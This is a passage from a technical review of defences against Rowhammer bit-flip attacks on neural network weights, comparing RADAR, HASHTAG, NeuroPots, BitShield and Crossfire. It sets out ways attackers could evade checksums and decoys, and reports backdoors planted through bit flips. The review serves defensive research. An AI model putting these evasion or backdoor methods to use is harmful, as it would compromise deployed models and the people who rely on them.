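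HASHTAG chooses which layers to check by estimating how much the loss would change if each weight's sign were reversed. The estimate is the square of the product of the weight and its gradient. A layer's score is the average estimate for its five most sensitive weights, and HASHTAG checks the highest-scoring layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran PBFA 50 times on each of six image classifiers, using different random data. Checking one layer was enough to detect every attack on VGG-11 and AlexNet. ResNet-18 and ResNet-20 needed two layers, ResNet-34 needed three, and MobileNet-V2 needed five of its 53. With no misses in 50 runs, the true miss rate for each classifier could still be as high as about 6%.

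Their comparison with earlier defences puts both kinds of detection rate in the same column. The table below separates them.

| Model | Defence | Detection | Measured over | False positives | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Weight encoding | 96% | Attacks | 12% | 47 KB |
| ResNet-20 | RADAR, $G = 8$ | 97.5% | Flips | 0% | 8.2 KB |
| ResNet-20 | HASHTAG, 2 layers | 100% | Attacks | 0% | 0.5 KB |
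| ResNet-20 | HASHTAG, 8 layers | 100% | Flips | 0% | 2.1 KB |
| ResNet-18 | RADAR, $G = 512$ | 96.2% | Flips | 0% | 5.6 KB |
| ResNet-18 | HASHTAG, 7 layers | 100% | Flips | 0% | 1.8 KB |
| ResNet-34 | Weight encoding | 100% | Attacks | 4% | 302 KB |
| ResNet-34 | HASHTAG, 3 layers | 100% | Attacks | 0% | 0.8 KB |
| MobileNet-V2 | Weight encoding | 100% | Attacks | 6% | 26 KB |
| MobileNet-V2 | HASHTAG, 5 layers | 100% | Attacks | 0% | 1.3 KB |

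In the rows for 7 and 8 layers, HASHTAG checks enough layers to cover every flip, which makes the comparison with RADAR fairer. But HASHTAG detects a flip only as a failed check on the whole layer, which can contain more than a million weights. Zeroing that many weights would destroy the network, so the user has to reload the model instead. The false-positive rates aren't directly comparable either. HASHTAG never flags an unchanged layer, but it flags any harmless random flip in a layer it checks, an alarm the weight-encoding detector is designed to avoid.

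Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that a checksum over a large group misses more than their hash does, and this is true within one group. Two MSB flips in the same group escape RADAR half the time and escape the hash about 0.4% of the time. But two random MSB flips in a layer of $N$ groups escape RADAR with probability $1/(2N)$, which is lower than the hash's 1 in 256 if the layer has more than 128 groups, or about 65,000 weights at $G = 512$.

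A more serious objection to checking selected layers is that PBFA's targets depend on the attacker's data. Liu and Wen, two of the three designers of the weight-encoding detector, later raised this objection in *NeuroPots*. They and their colleagues attacked ResNet-20 three times with 20 flips, using a different random batch of data each time. Each attack concentrated on a few layers, but no layer was hit in all three.

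This is consistent with HASHTAG's perfect score on ResNet-20, because two layers can together cover every attack even if neither is hit every time. But it means that a defender needs many trial attacks to choose the layers, and that attacks with different data or a different goal could miss them. Choosing at random works less well, as Liu and colleagues had to monitor at least half the neurons in ResNet-20 to detect more than 90% of attacks. One of their attacks needed 14 flips. If those flips hit weights belonging to unrelated neurons, monitoring half the neurons would miss the attack only about once in 16,000 times. The much higher miss rate suggests that the flips affect only a few neurons.

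An attacker who avoids the checked layers is a bigger problem than a change of data. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume that the attacker knows which layers HASHTAG checks, but their experiments used standard PBFA, which isn't designed to avoid them. An attacker with that knowledge could search only the other layers. This might take more flips, but the hash wouldn't detect any of them.

Checking every layer closes this gap, and with a hash it takes very little storage. Most of HASHTAG's storage is the 256-byte table, which all layers can share. Signatures for all 21 layers of ResNet-18 plus a shared table would take 277 bytes, about a twentieth of RADAR's 5.6 KB. Checking only a few layers therefore mainly saves running time. RADAR uses more storage because it checks smaller groups, which narrows the damage down to a few hundred weights.

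## What the checksum leaves unprotected

Secret signs and secret groups keep an attacker from learning which flips of the most significant bits would cancel in a sum. They do not stop an attacker who flips lower bits, changes values outside the sums, tampers with the signatures or the checking program, alters weights after the check, or learns the secrets.

### Lower bits

The optional third signature bit is meant to detect an attacker who flips bit 6. On ResNet-20, that attacker needed about 30 flips to do as much damage as 10 MSB flips, though each bit-6 flip moves a weight half as far as an MSB flip. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who flip only bits below bit 6. If the number of flips needed tripled again at each lower bit, the same damage would take about 90 flips of bit 5 or 270 of bit 4.

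The three-bit signature detects half of all lone bit-5 flips. It would almost certainly detect an attack made of 90 such flips, but about 45 of them would stay in the model if the operator zeroed the flagged groups and kept running.

These estimates concern attackers who want to wreck the model's accuracy. An attacker may instead plant a backdoor, which makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a trigger pattern. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes, so the check may be the operator's only warning. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), Tol and colleagues planted backdoors using at most one bit flip in each 4-kilobyte page of memory. Their attack on VGG-16 took 100 flips. Inputs with the trigger then got the attacker's answer 91% of the time, while accuracy on clean images stayed near 92.6%.

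Tol and colleagues write that an attacker could bypass RADAR by making the search avoid MSBs, but they did not test this. Scattered flips rarely share a group, so each one has its own chance of raising an alarm. The three-bit signature would miss all 100 flips in about one attack in 600 if they all hit bit 2, and in about one in five if they all hit bit 0. It is unclear whether such small changes could plant a backdoor.

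They also estimate that protecting every bit of ResNet-20 would slow inference by 40.11%. This is eight times RADAR's share of the running time (3.5 of 69.8 milliseconds), as if each bit position needed its own check. But a single addition already includes all eight bits, so a longer signature needs more storage and hardly any more time. Each extra signature bit guarantees detection of single flips in one more bit position. Storing all nine bits of the total would catch any single flip, and would take about 25 KB for ResNet-18 at $G = 512$ instead of 5.6 KB.

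The nine bits would also show how much the sum has changed, so an operator could zero a group if its sum has changed by 64 or more and schedule a reload if the change is smaller.

### Numbers outside the 8-bit weights

CoarseHammer, a 2026 attack, avoids the checksum by targeting biases and normalization weights. Abumandour and colleagues point out that most defences for stored parameters protect only the weights. RADAR's checksum groups contain 8-bit weights. HASHTAG, the layer hash from Javaheripi and Koushanfar, covers the layers that a gradient search would attack, and NeuroPots guards decoy weights that lure such a search. CoarseHammer doesn't use gradients, so nothing directs it toward those layers or decoys.

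Running RADAR's sum over the biases as well would miss the most damaging bit flips. A bias is usually a 32-bit integer, and flipping its bit $k$ changes the group sum by $2^k$. From bit 9 upward, this change is a multiple of 512, so the signature stays the same. An odd modulus, such as the 127 that the Facebook team chose, would catch every single bit flip. Keeping a full copy of the biases on the chip may be simpler. ResNet-18 has about 5,800 biases when its normalization is merged into them, and they take up 23 KB.

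Monitoring the model's behaviour instead of its stored weights did not help much either. Abumandour and colleagues tried clipping each layer's outputs to their normal range. This left the attack's success rate unchanged on five image classifiers and a speech model, because 8-bit arithmetic already clips outputs to nearly the same range. They also compared the model's predictions with those of a smaller second model. After an attack on both models, the comparison flagged more than 96% of inputs. The defence then repeats the calculation, but with the same damaged weights.

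### The stored signatures

Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) object in *DeepNcode* that an attacker who targets the checksum itself can break RADAR with one additional fault. If the attacker can reach the signatures, hiding one flipped weight takes slightly more, 1.5 signature flips on average. An MSB flip moves the signature one step up or down the cycle 00, 01, 10, 11, and half of these steps change one stored bit while the other half change both. The attacker has to change the signature in every affected group, so a 10-flip attack becomes one of about 25 flips.

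To hide a bit flip by altering the signatures, an attacker would also have to know which signature covers the flipped weight and how the flip changes that signature. The secret grouping and signs hide both. Without those secrets, an attacker who can alter the signatures can easily cause false alarms, which make RADAR zero out intact groups of weights, but cannot reliably hide a real flip.

RADAR protects the signatures by keeping them in SRAM on the processor chip, where Rowhammer has no effect. This works best on an accelerator with private on-chip memory. On an ordinary processor, most on-chip memory is cache, and the hardware moves data from the cache back to DRAM when it fills up. Unless the program can lock the signatures in the cache or use a separate on-chip memory, they will sometimes be in DRAM with the weights.

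Other kinds of fault can also affect on-chip memory. Abumandour and colleagues cite experiments in which a laser beam changed the memory's contents, and others in which one user of a shared FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, disturbed another user's memory. Laser attacks require physical access, so they matter for devices in the field but hardly for a guarded data centre.

An alternative to on-chip storage is an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from all other software, including the kernel. This would help against attacks like GPUThor, which gained administrator rights. An enclave's data usually still sits in DRAM in encrypted form, so the effect of a bit flip there depends on the processor. If the processor checks the integrity of the memory, it detects the flip. If it only encrypts the data in blocks of 16 bytes, one flip scrambles 64 signatures. About 48 of them no longer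 match, so the attacker causes a burst of false alarms and does not hide any change to the weights.

DeepNcode avoids the need for protected storage by making the weights harder to change. It stores each weight as a longer codeword, chosen so that turning one valid weight into another takes several bit flips. In the paper's example, one flip turns a 4-bit weight of 5 into −3, but the same change takes seven flips once the weight is encoded. On 8-bit networks, attacks needed 11 to 12 times as many flips. The encoding takes 50% to 125% more memory, whereas RADAR's signatures add about 0.05% to ResNet-18's memory.

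DeepNcode's protection still depends on attackers being unable to alter the program that decodes the weights. Velčický and colleagues assume that this program is stored in flash memory, which Rowhammer cannot affect. That is reasonable for many small embedded devices, but servers and desktop computers run their programs from DRAM.

### The checking code

Program code in DRAM is as exposed to bit flips as the weights are. This matters most for models that a compiler has turned into standalone programs, because the checking code is then in the same file as the model. In *BitShield*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compiled 13 image classifiers this way and flipped every bit of their code, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of these flips reduced the model to random guessing. Quantization makes weights harder to attack, but it gave the code little protection. The three quantized programs still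 had between about 11,600 and 15,800 vulnerable bits each.

An attack on code leaves the weights intact, so every checksum still matches. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023), from the same group, had already made this point and warned that the checking routines may become targets themselves. BitShield gives an example in which one bit flip makes a function return early. The program would then skip any checksum comparison later in that function.

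Chen and colleagues compared BitShield with three earlier defences only on attacks against weights, because none of the three protects code. Aegis lets a model finish at randomly chosen early layers, DeepAttest checks a fingerprint embedded in the weights, and NeuroPots uses decoys. The simulated attackers knew each defence and tried to evade it. Chen and colleagues do not measure how often attacks on code succeed against a real weight defence.

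| Defence | Attacks on weights stopped | Slowdown | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 63.76% | None | 1.24 |
| DeepAttest | 90.00% | 7.20% | 0.09 or less |
| NeuroPots | 100% | 3.93% | 1.38 |
| BitShield | 92.52% | 2.47% | 0 |

Chen and colleagues left RADAR out of this comparison. NeuroPots protected weights better than BitShield did, so the reason to choose BitShield is that it protects code.

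BitShield makes the program compute a checksum of its own code before each layer of the model and deliberately crash if the result is wrong. An attacker could skip these comparisons, so a second defense makes the checksum part of the arithmetic, which leaves no single comparison to disable. The program calculates how strongly the model's last layer would have to change to turn its prediction into a random guess, and checks that this quantity lies in the range seen on the training data. During compilation, BitShield scrambles some of the numbers in this calculation using the correct code checksum, and the running program unscrambles them using the checksum it has just computed. If the code has changed, the numbers come out wrong and the result should fall outside the normal range.

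None of 5,000 simulated attacks on code protected by BitShield succeeded, but 2,346 of them never tested its run-time checks because the attacker found no usable bits to flip in the simulated memory. The two checks caught 2,511 attacks, and the other 143 did too little damage to count as successes. BitShield stopped fewer attacks on weights when attackers tried harder to avoid it, and about 15% succeeded at the highest evasion setting. Its deliberate crash also lets an attacker take the model offline with one bit flip.

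RADAR could borrow the idea of making the check's result part of the calculation, although Li and colleagues' version uses an ordinary comparison. A checker built into the hardware, like those of Rahaman and colleagues, has no code in DRAM to corrupt. Neither approach would protect the rest of the model's program. BitShield protects it, but only for compiled models, which Abumandour and colleagues note excludes models that run in general frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and llama.cpp. Those frameworks are also vulnerable to an attack called FrameFlip, which corrupts the mathematical library that the framework shares with other programs.

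### The time of the check

RADAR checks weights as they move from DRAM into the cache. Rowhammer cannot change a weight once it is in the cache, so the check is safe as long as the processor uses the copy it checked. Li and colleagues assume a design that reads each weight from DRAM only once.

Interleaving makes it harder to keep checked weights in cache until they are used. In the experiments, the members of a group lie about $G$ places apart, so a group of 512 can span 256 KB of weights. The simulated processor has a 32 KB first-level cache and a 64 KB second-level cache, so in a large layer it would have to evict the first weights of a group before reading the last. If it finishes the check before starting the calculation, it has to read those weights from DRAM again, and they could have changed in between. If it computes the sums during the calculation, it reads each weight only once,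 but it detects a mismatch only after using the bad weight. It would then have to repeat part of the layer with the group set to zero.

The gap is short, and a flip that lands in it should go undetected for only one inference. Tol and colleagues note that Rowhammer flips stay in memory until the system reloads the weights from disk, so the next check would detect the flip. They took 400 milliseconds to hammer a single row, while a whole ResNet-20 inference takes 70 milliseconds in Li and colleagues' simulation. The two figures come from different machines, but they suggest that hitting the gap repeatedly would be difficult.

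Periodic checks leave a much larger gap. At 70 milliseconds per inference, a model that runs continuously makes about 51,000 predictions between hourly checks, and a flip at a random moment would affect about half of them on average. Li and colleagues cite DeepHammer as an attack that gets around such checks by flipping bits while the model runs.

A single check when the model loads is weaker still. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) attacked a computer whose processor and built-in graphics unit share the same memory. The attack flipped bits after the program had given the graphics unit access to the weights but before the first inference, so a check during loading would have found nothing wrong. Over three image classifiers, each at two levels of precision, the resulting backdoors worked on 88.9% of inputs with the trigger, and accuracy on clean inputs averaged 86.3%. A check at every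 use could catch these flips, but it would have to examine the data that the graphics unit reads, because a copy in the main processor's cache might still be clean.

### Leaks and renewal of the secrets

RADAR has two secrets for each layer: a 16-bit key that decides the signs, and the stride, which is the distance in memory between successive members of a group. The key alone is of little use to an attacker, because RADAR assigns signs by position within the group and the attacker does not know any weight's position. The stride is more useful because it reveals which weights share a group, and two MSB flips in a known group cancel half the time even if the signs are secret. An attacker with both secrets can choose pairs that always cancel.

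An attacker who knows the stride might not need the key. If the 16 key bits simply repeat along a group of 512, members 16 places apart always have the same sign, whatever the key. Deriving a longer sequence of signs from a longer key would remove this weakness. The stride also needs to be random, but Li and colleagues used the group size plus a fixed offset in all their experiments. Even a random stride has fewer than 432 possible values in a layer with 432 weights, like the first layer of ResNet-20. A secret reordering of all the weights, which Rahaman and colleagues used for their error-correcting code, would offer far more possibilities.

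If the check fetches the members of a group one after another, the order of its memory reads may also reveal the stride. Li and colleagues accept that attackers can learn the weights through side channels, so it would be optimistic to assume that the reading order stays hidden.

An attacker can also learn about the secrets from whether the check detects each attempt, but each result reveals at most one bit. The key holds 16 bits, and a stride in ResNet-18's largest layer can hold at most about 21, so even an ideal series of attempts would need a few dozen results to determine both. Each attempt takes hammering time, leaves flips that can make the next result harder to interpret, and alerts the operator if detected. Stopping the model after an alarm makes detection easier for the attacker to see than quietly zeroing a group, but it also gives the operator a chance to change the secrets, which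 makes the earlier results useless.

Every golden signature depends on the key and the stride, so changing either means recomputing all of them. The arithmetic takes about as long as one round of checking, which in Li and colleagues' simulation is 3.5 milliseconds for ResNet-20 and 60 milliseconds for ResNet-18. Obtaining clean weights takes longer. If the operator computes the new signatures from the weights in DRAM, any flip that the old check missed becomes part of the new reference, and no later check will find it. The operator should therefore reload the weights from disk, verify the file with a cryptographic hash, and compute the signatures as the data enters the cache. For ResNet-18 this means reading about 11 MB, which is quick enough to do after every alarm.

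## Recovery by setting flagged groups to zero

Reloading clean weights repairs a model completely, but the model is unavailable while the operator stops it, fetches the copy or switches to a backup system. Li and colleagues wanted an immediate repair, so when a group's signature does not match, RADAR sets all $G$ weights in the group to zero and continues the calculation. It cannot zero only the damaged weight, because the signature identifies only the group. Interleaving spreads a group's members across the layer, so the program first finds their original positions (de-interleaving), then writes the zeros there and leaves the other weights unchanged.

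### Why zero is a reasonable guess

An MSB flip moves a weight by 128 steps, and no 8-bit weight is more than 128 steps from zero, so zero is never a worse guess than the flipped value. If a flip turns 5 into −123, zero is off by only 5. Most of the weights that PBFA attacks lie between −32 and 32, and zero removes at least three quarters of the error for those weights. A flip of bit 6 moves a weight by 64 steps, so zero is then the better guess only if the original weight was less than 64 steps from zero.

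Zeroing a group also erases its other weights, which were correct. If the weights have a standard deviation of 20 steps, the flip adds $128^2 = 16{,}384$ to the layer's squared error, while zeroing a group of $G$ weights removes the flip and adds about $400\,G$. The two are equal at $G = 41$. At $G = 512$, zeroing adds 12.5 times as much squared error as the flip did, yet it recovers most of the accuracy.

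Zeroing a group probably does less harm than the flip because it spreads the error out. ResNet-18 has four early layers with 64 filters each. A filter is the set of weights that produces one output channel, here 576 weights. A flip puts its whole error into one filter, shifting that filter's output by 128 steps times one input. Zeroing an interleaved group of 512 removes about eight weights from each filter. If their errors are independent, each output shifts by about $\sqrt{8 \times 400} \approx 57$ steps times a typical input. PBFA also picks the flip that does the most harm, whereas most of the zeroed weights are in the group by chance.

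Without interleaving, a group of 512 neighbouring weights would cover almost 90% of one filter in these layers, so zeroing the group would remove most of the filter. Interleaving can improve recovery both by detecting more flips and by spreading the zeroed weights across more filters. Li and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

### Accuracy after recovery

Li and colleagues measured accuracy after PBFA had flipped 5 or 10 bits and RADAR had zeroed the groups it flagged. The clean models had accuracies of 90.15% (ResNet-20) and 69.79% (ResNet-18).

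| Model | Flips | Accuracy without recovery (%) | Group size | Zeroing, no interleaving (%) | Zeroing, interleaving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 40.72 | 8 | 82.66 | 85.64 |
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 40.72 | 16 | 76.39 | 83.72 |
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 40.72 | 32 | 68.06 | 73.35 |
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 18.01 | 8 | 80.86 | 81.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 18.01 | 16 | 70.53 | 77.96 |
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 18.01 | 32 | 61.62 | 61.32 |
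| ResNet-18 | 5 | 5.66 | 128 | 66.60 | 67.51 |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 5.66 | 256 | 65.12 | 66.15 |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 5.66 | 512 | 62.89 | 62.87 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.18 | 128 | 62.69 | 66.33 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.18 | 256 | 59.95 | 64.96 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.18 | 512 | 57.46 | 60.69 |

The abstract of the RADAR paper gives a recovered accuracy "above 69%" for ResNet-18 after ten flips, but the best result in the table is 66.33%, and accuracy is at most 67.51% even after five flips. The introduction and conclusion give more than 60%, which matches the table. The 69% may be the clean accuracy, given by mistake.

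Li and colleagues also write that recovery is "consistently better" with interleaving. This is true of ten of the twelve pairs, with gains of up to 7.4 percentage points. In the other two, interleaving made recovery worse, by 0.30 points for ResNet-20 and 0.02 points for ResNet-18. The paper does not give the variation between runs, so these two differences may be noise.

### The accuracy that zeroing costs

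Ten flagged groups of 512 contain 5,120 weights, or 0.04% of the roughly 11.7 million in ResNet-18. Accuracy after recovery is still 9.1 points below the clean model's. ResNet-20 also loses 9.1 points at $G = 8$, where ten groups make up 0.03% of its weights.

Some of this loss comes from flips that the check misses, about one in 25 on ResNet-18, which stay in the model. With interleaved weights, the detection rate hardly depends on group size, but the loss of accuracy does. After ten flips, the loss is 3.5 points at $G = 128$, 4.8 at $G = 256$ and 9.1 at $G = 512$. Extending a straight line through the first and last of these values to a group size of zero gives a loss of about 1.6 points, which is a rough estimate of the damage from missed flips. By this estimate, zeroing causes about 7.5 of the 9.1 points lost at $G = 512$.

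Deleting one weight in 2,300 at random should reduce accuracy by much less than that. The obvious explanation is that the flips are in small, sensitive layers, where a group is a large share of the weights. A group of 512 is 5.4% of ResNet-18's first layer, which has 9,408 weights, but only 0.02% of the largest layers, which have about 2.4 million. If all ten groups were in the first five layers along the network's main path, zeroing would delete 3.3% of those layers' weights.

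There is some evidence that the flips do land there. Rahaman and colleagues report that every network they studied had a few fragile early or narrow layers that held few weights, and that the flips of a progressive bit search cluster in a few early layers. Liu and colleagues list every flip from three attacks on VGG-16, and all 29 are in the first seven layers or the last one. By the standard layer sizes for VGG-16, those eight layers hold about 5% of its weights. The decoys in this network may have influenced the choice of layers, though.

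Other evidence is less favourable to this explanation. When Rahaman and colleagues scored every weight of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by the damage an attack on it would do, the most damaging 1% of weights were in layers that held 24.8% of the model. Deleting 5,120 weights from a quarter of the network removes less than 0.2% of that quarter, which seems too little to cause a 7.5-point loss. The explanation therefore works only if most of the flips were in the smallest of the fragile layers, and Li and colleagues do not say which layers their flips hit. A simple control would be to zero ten random groups in a clean model, first anywhere and then only in the early layers, and compare the losses.

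If the explanation is right, an operator should use smaller groups in the small layers. At $G = 16$, the first layer of ResNet-18 would need only 147 bytes of signatures, and recovering from a flip there would zero 0.17% of the layer instead of 5.4%.

### Attacks with many flips

The accuracy loss grows with the number of flips, because each new flip usually causes another group to be set to zero. Going from five flips to ten raised the loss from 4.5 to 9.1 points on ResNet-20 at $G = 8$, and from 6.9 to 9.1 points on ResNet-18 at $G = 512$. When Li and colleagues added ten cancelling flips to PBFA's ten on ResNet-20, accuracy after recovery was low without interleaving but much higher with interleaving and small groups.

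When bit flips are random, zeroing the flagged groups could easily do more harm than the flips themselves. Averaged over the eight bit positions, about a quarter of random flips change a two-bit signature. A hundred random flips in ResNet-18 would therefore make RADAR zero about 25 groups, or 12,800 weights at $G = 512$. Without any defence, a hundred random flips lower this model's accuracy by less than one point. The loss from zeroing might be small too, because the deleted groups would mostly be in large, robust layers.

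Newer Rowhammer attacks can cause far more flips. At the flip densities that GPUThor reached with error correction off, an 8-bit ResNet-18 would contain about 840 to 4,400 flips, and RADAR would zero roughly 1% to 5% of its groups. A model this damaged needs a reload, and so many mismatches at once would be a clear signal to start one.

### Triggering the zeroing on purpose

An attacker can also exploit the zeroing itself. Flipping any one MSB in a group makes RADAR zero the other $G - 1$ weights, which are intact, and the attacker doesn't need to know the mask or the grouping. Rowhammer can flip only certain cells, about 33 per million in the median DDR4 module mentioned earlier. A specific MSB therefore has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being in such a cell, while a group of 512 weights has about a 1 in 60 chance of having at least one MSB in such a cell. In practice both chances are about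 half as large, because most cells flip in only one direction.

For a large layer, this is a poor way to attack. PBFA's ten flips reduce ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.18% without a defence and to about 61% with zeroing at $G = 512$, so the defence still removes most of the damage. Small layers are more exposed. At that group size, seven random MSB flips in the first layer of ResNet-18 would set almost 30% of its weights to zero. The first layer of MobileNet-V2 has only two groups, so one flip in each would zero the whole layer and leave a network that gives the same answer for every image. Li and colleagues did not test this kind of attacker. Smaller groups in small layers would again be the natural remedy.

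The damage also accumulates, because neither way of zeroing a group restores its weights. If the program zeroes only the copy in the cache, the flipped bit stays in DRAM and RADAR zeroes the group again at each load. If the program writes the zeros back to DRAM, the group's sum becomes zero and its signature becomes 00. The golden signature differs from 00 in about three cases out of four, and the group then keeps failing the check. In the remaining cases the group passes, and the operator gets no further warning that 512 weights are missing. A program that writes zeros back should therefore log the groups it has zeroed.

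An operator can limit the harm, for instance by stopping the model when more than a certain share of any layer is zero. An attacker can then force a stop with a handful of flips. Every defence that reacts to an alarm by stopping or reloading has this problem, but zeroing has it to a lesser degree because a single flip doesn't interrupt the service.

### Reloading the damaged part

Zeroing can be a temporary repair. The program can zero a group, continue running, and read the correct weights from disk in the background. For a small classifier, reloading the whole file is probably simpler. For large models, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) argue in *BitFlipScope* that replacing all the weights is often infeasible because storage and networks are too slow. They add that operators may store checkpoints in pieces or as incremental changes, and that the stored copies may also be corrupt. Their method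 therefore first finds the damaged part of the model, then compares only a small subset of the weights with the clean copy.

RADAR's flags identify which groups to reload from a clean copy of the model file. With interleaving, the members of a group of 512 are spread over about 256 KB of the file, so reloading ten flagged groups requires reading at most about 2.6 MB, however large the model is. Li and colleagues do not propose reloading, but it would restore the intact weights lost to zeroing within moments and leave only the flips that the checksums missed.

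Repairing individual weights would also reduce the loss. Karamat and colleagues describe a defence for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, that replaces the lowest bit of every weight with a parity bit and zeroes any weight whose parity is wrong. It kept accuracy above 85% at error rates of up to 2 flipped bits in 100,000. The defence in effect zeroes groups of one weight and takes no extra memory. However, the parity bit is in DRAM next to the bits it protects, so an attacker can hide an MSB flip by flipping any second bit of the same weight. Error-correcting codes, such as the one from Rahaman and colleagues, restore the original bits.

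### NeuroPots: decoys with a backup

NeuroPots, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023, makes exact repair cheap by persuading the attacker to hit weights for which the defender has a spare copy. The defender picks a few neurons at random in several layers and turns them into decoys, or honey neurons. In the simpler version, the defender multiplies a neuron's output $o$ by a factor $\gamma$, typically between 1 and 3, and divides the weights that read this output by $\gamma$. The next layer receives almost the same total as before. But if an attacker now changes one of those weights by $\Delta w$, the next layer receives

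$$\left(\frac{w}{\gamma} + \Delta w\right)\gamma\,o = (w + \gamma\,\Delta w)\,o ,$$

so the flip does $\gamma$ times as much damage. The gradient for the weight is also larger, since it is proportional to the output that feeds the weight. A search like PBFA looks for large gradients and large damage and therefore tends to choose the decoys.

When the model runs, the defence adds up the decoy weights in each filter and compares the result with a stored sum. If the two differ, it replaces that filter's decoy weights with clean copies from protected memory. For ResNet-34, the clean copies take up 99 KB, about 0.5% of the model, and the check adds 5.1% to the running time.

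Liu and colleagues attacked each of six models 50 times with each kind of attack and detected nearly all the attacks. They counted a repair as successful if accuracy returned to within three points of the original model's. For plain PBFA, the repair succeeded in 84% to 98% of attacks, depending on the model. The rate was lower against DeepHammer, whose flips are more scattered, and against attackers who suspected decoys and avoided the weights with the largest gradients. The lowest rate was 64%, for ResNet-34.

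Accuracy can recover even when the decoys miss some flips. In one attack on VGG-16, they caught only six of ten flips, but repairing those six raised accuracy from 10.84% to 91.34%. PBFA chooses each flip to add to the damage of the earlier ones, so the later flips do little once the first few are repaired. The same should apply to RADAR, which also misses some flips, though few.

RADAR's average result for ResNet-18 meets the three-point standard only after five flips at $G = 128$ with interleaving, and fails it after ten flips at every group size in the table. But NeuroPots has drawbacks that RADAR lacks. It lowers the accuracy of the unattacked model by up to about two points and makes the model easier to break. PBFA needed an average of 4 flips instead of 13 on ResNet-20, and 10 instead of 32 on VGG-16. An attacker who knows where the decoys are can also avoid them, and the defence then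 detects nothing. Liu and colleagues respond by adding more decoys in sensitive layers and making other neurons less sensitive, which raised the number of flips such an attacker needed on ResNet-20 from 14 to 243.

### Crossfire: finding the single damaged weight

*Crossfire*, designed for graph neural networks, combines decoys with a way of locating damaged weights outside them. To prepare the network, the defender first prunes it by setting the smallest 75% of the weights in each layer to zero. PBFA mostly hits weights near zero, so many of its targets in a pruned network were exactly zero before the attack, and zeroing them restores their original values.

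The defender then stores a 4-byte hash of each layer and a 2-byte hash of the sum of every row and column of its weight matrix. If the layer hash changes, the rows and columns with wrong hashes intersect at the damaged weight. Crossfire restores the weight from a backup if it belongs to a decoy. Otherwise, if the value is outside the range of the layer's clean weights, it clears the top bits one by one until the value fits. If neither repair makes the layer hash match, it sets the weight to zero.

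Several flips make the location step ambiguous. Two flips in different rows and columns produce four intersections, two of which are intact weights. Ten flips in one layer can produce 100 intersections, 90 of them intact. The hashes are also computed from sums, so two MSB flips that cancel in a row leave its hash unchanged. The layer hash would still detect the change, but the row would not be flagged.

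Clearing bits works only for some flips. It turns −123 back into 5, but if the attacker changed −5 into 123, the top bit is already clear. In a layer whose weights lie between −50 and 60, the procedure would clear the next bit and stop at 59 instead of restoring −5.

*Crossfire* reports 2,160 runs on six sets of molecules, with 5 to 55 flips per run, comparing its defence with NeuroPots and with RADAR at $G = 16$. Half of the runs used PBFA and half used IBFA, an attack on graph networks that tries to make the model give the same output for different graphs. The table shows average prediction quality after repair, on scales where 1 is perfect.

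| Dataset | Clean | PBFA, RADAR | PBFA, NeuroPots | PBFA, Crossfire | IBFA, RADAR | IBFA, NeuroPots | IBFA, Crossfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bace | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| hiv | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| muv | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| pcba | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| tox21 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
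| toxcast | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Zeroing does better here than the paper's summary suggests. RADAR matches or beats Crossfire on five of the six datasets under PBFA and on four under IBFA. Its one bad failure is on the hiv dataset under IBFA, where its score recovers only to 0.58, compared with a clean score of 0.71. Recovered scores average about 97% of the clean scores for RADAR and 98% for Crossfire, although rounding makes these averages imprecise. This gap of about one point is much smaller than the paper's headline gain of 10.85% in prediction quality over its competitors.

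Crossfire's main advantage is that it can restore the network exactly, which the operator can confirm from the layer hashes without test data. Averaged over the datasets, it did so in 59% of PBFA runs and 31% of IBFA runs, compared with about 39% and 9% for NeuroPots. RADAR never restored the network exactly, because it sets correct weights to zero along with the damaged one.

As with NeuroPots, the preparation seems to make the model more fragile. Before repair, the attacked networks scored lower with Crossfire than with RADAR in ten of the twelve comparisons and the same in the other two. *Crossfire* reports no significant increase in vulnerability, but it used a threshold of 0.001. Its p-value was 0.005, which would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

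### Training models to tolerate the loss

Another approach is to train the network so that it loses less accuracy when its weights change. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the loss's curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move away from their trained values. They estimate the curvature from the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. A model in a flatter region should lose less accuracy when a bit flips or a group is set to zero. PBFA needed 31 flips to break a ResNet-18 trained this way, compared with 13 without the penalty.

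They then combined this training with a version of RADAR. After an attack and recovery, the flatter ResNet-20 reached 88.23% accuracy at $G = 8$, compared with 81.13% for ordinary training. The flatter ResNet-18 reached 64.88% at $G = 512$, compared with 60.18%. The flatter training reduced the accuracy loss by about four fifths for ResNet-20 and roughly half for ResNet-18.

Pranto and colleagues describe the attack as 15 random flips, which cannot be right. Random flips do far less damage, and the ordinary ResNet-20's accuracy after the attack is 18.01%, exactly what Li and colleagues report for ten PBFA flips. The baseline result probably came from a targeted attack or was taken from Li and colleagues' paper, and it is unclear whether the flatter models faced the same attack.

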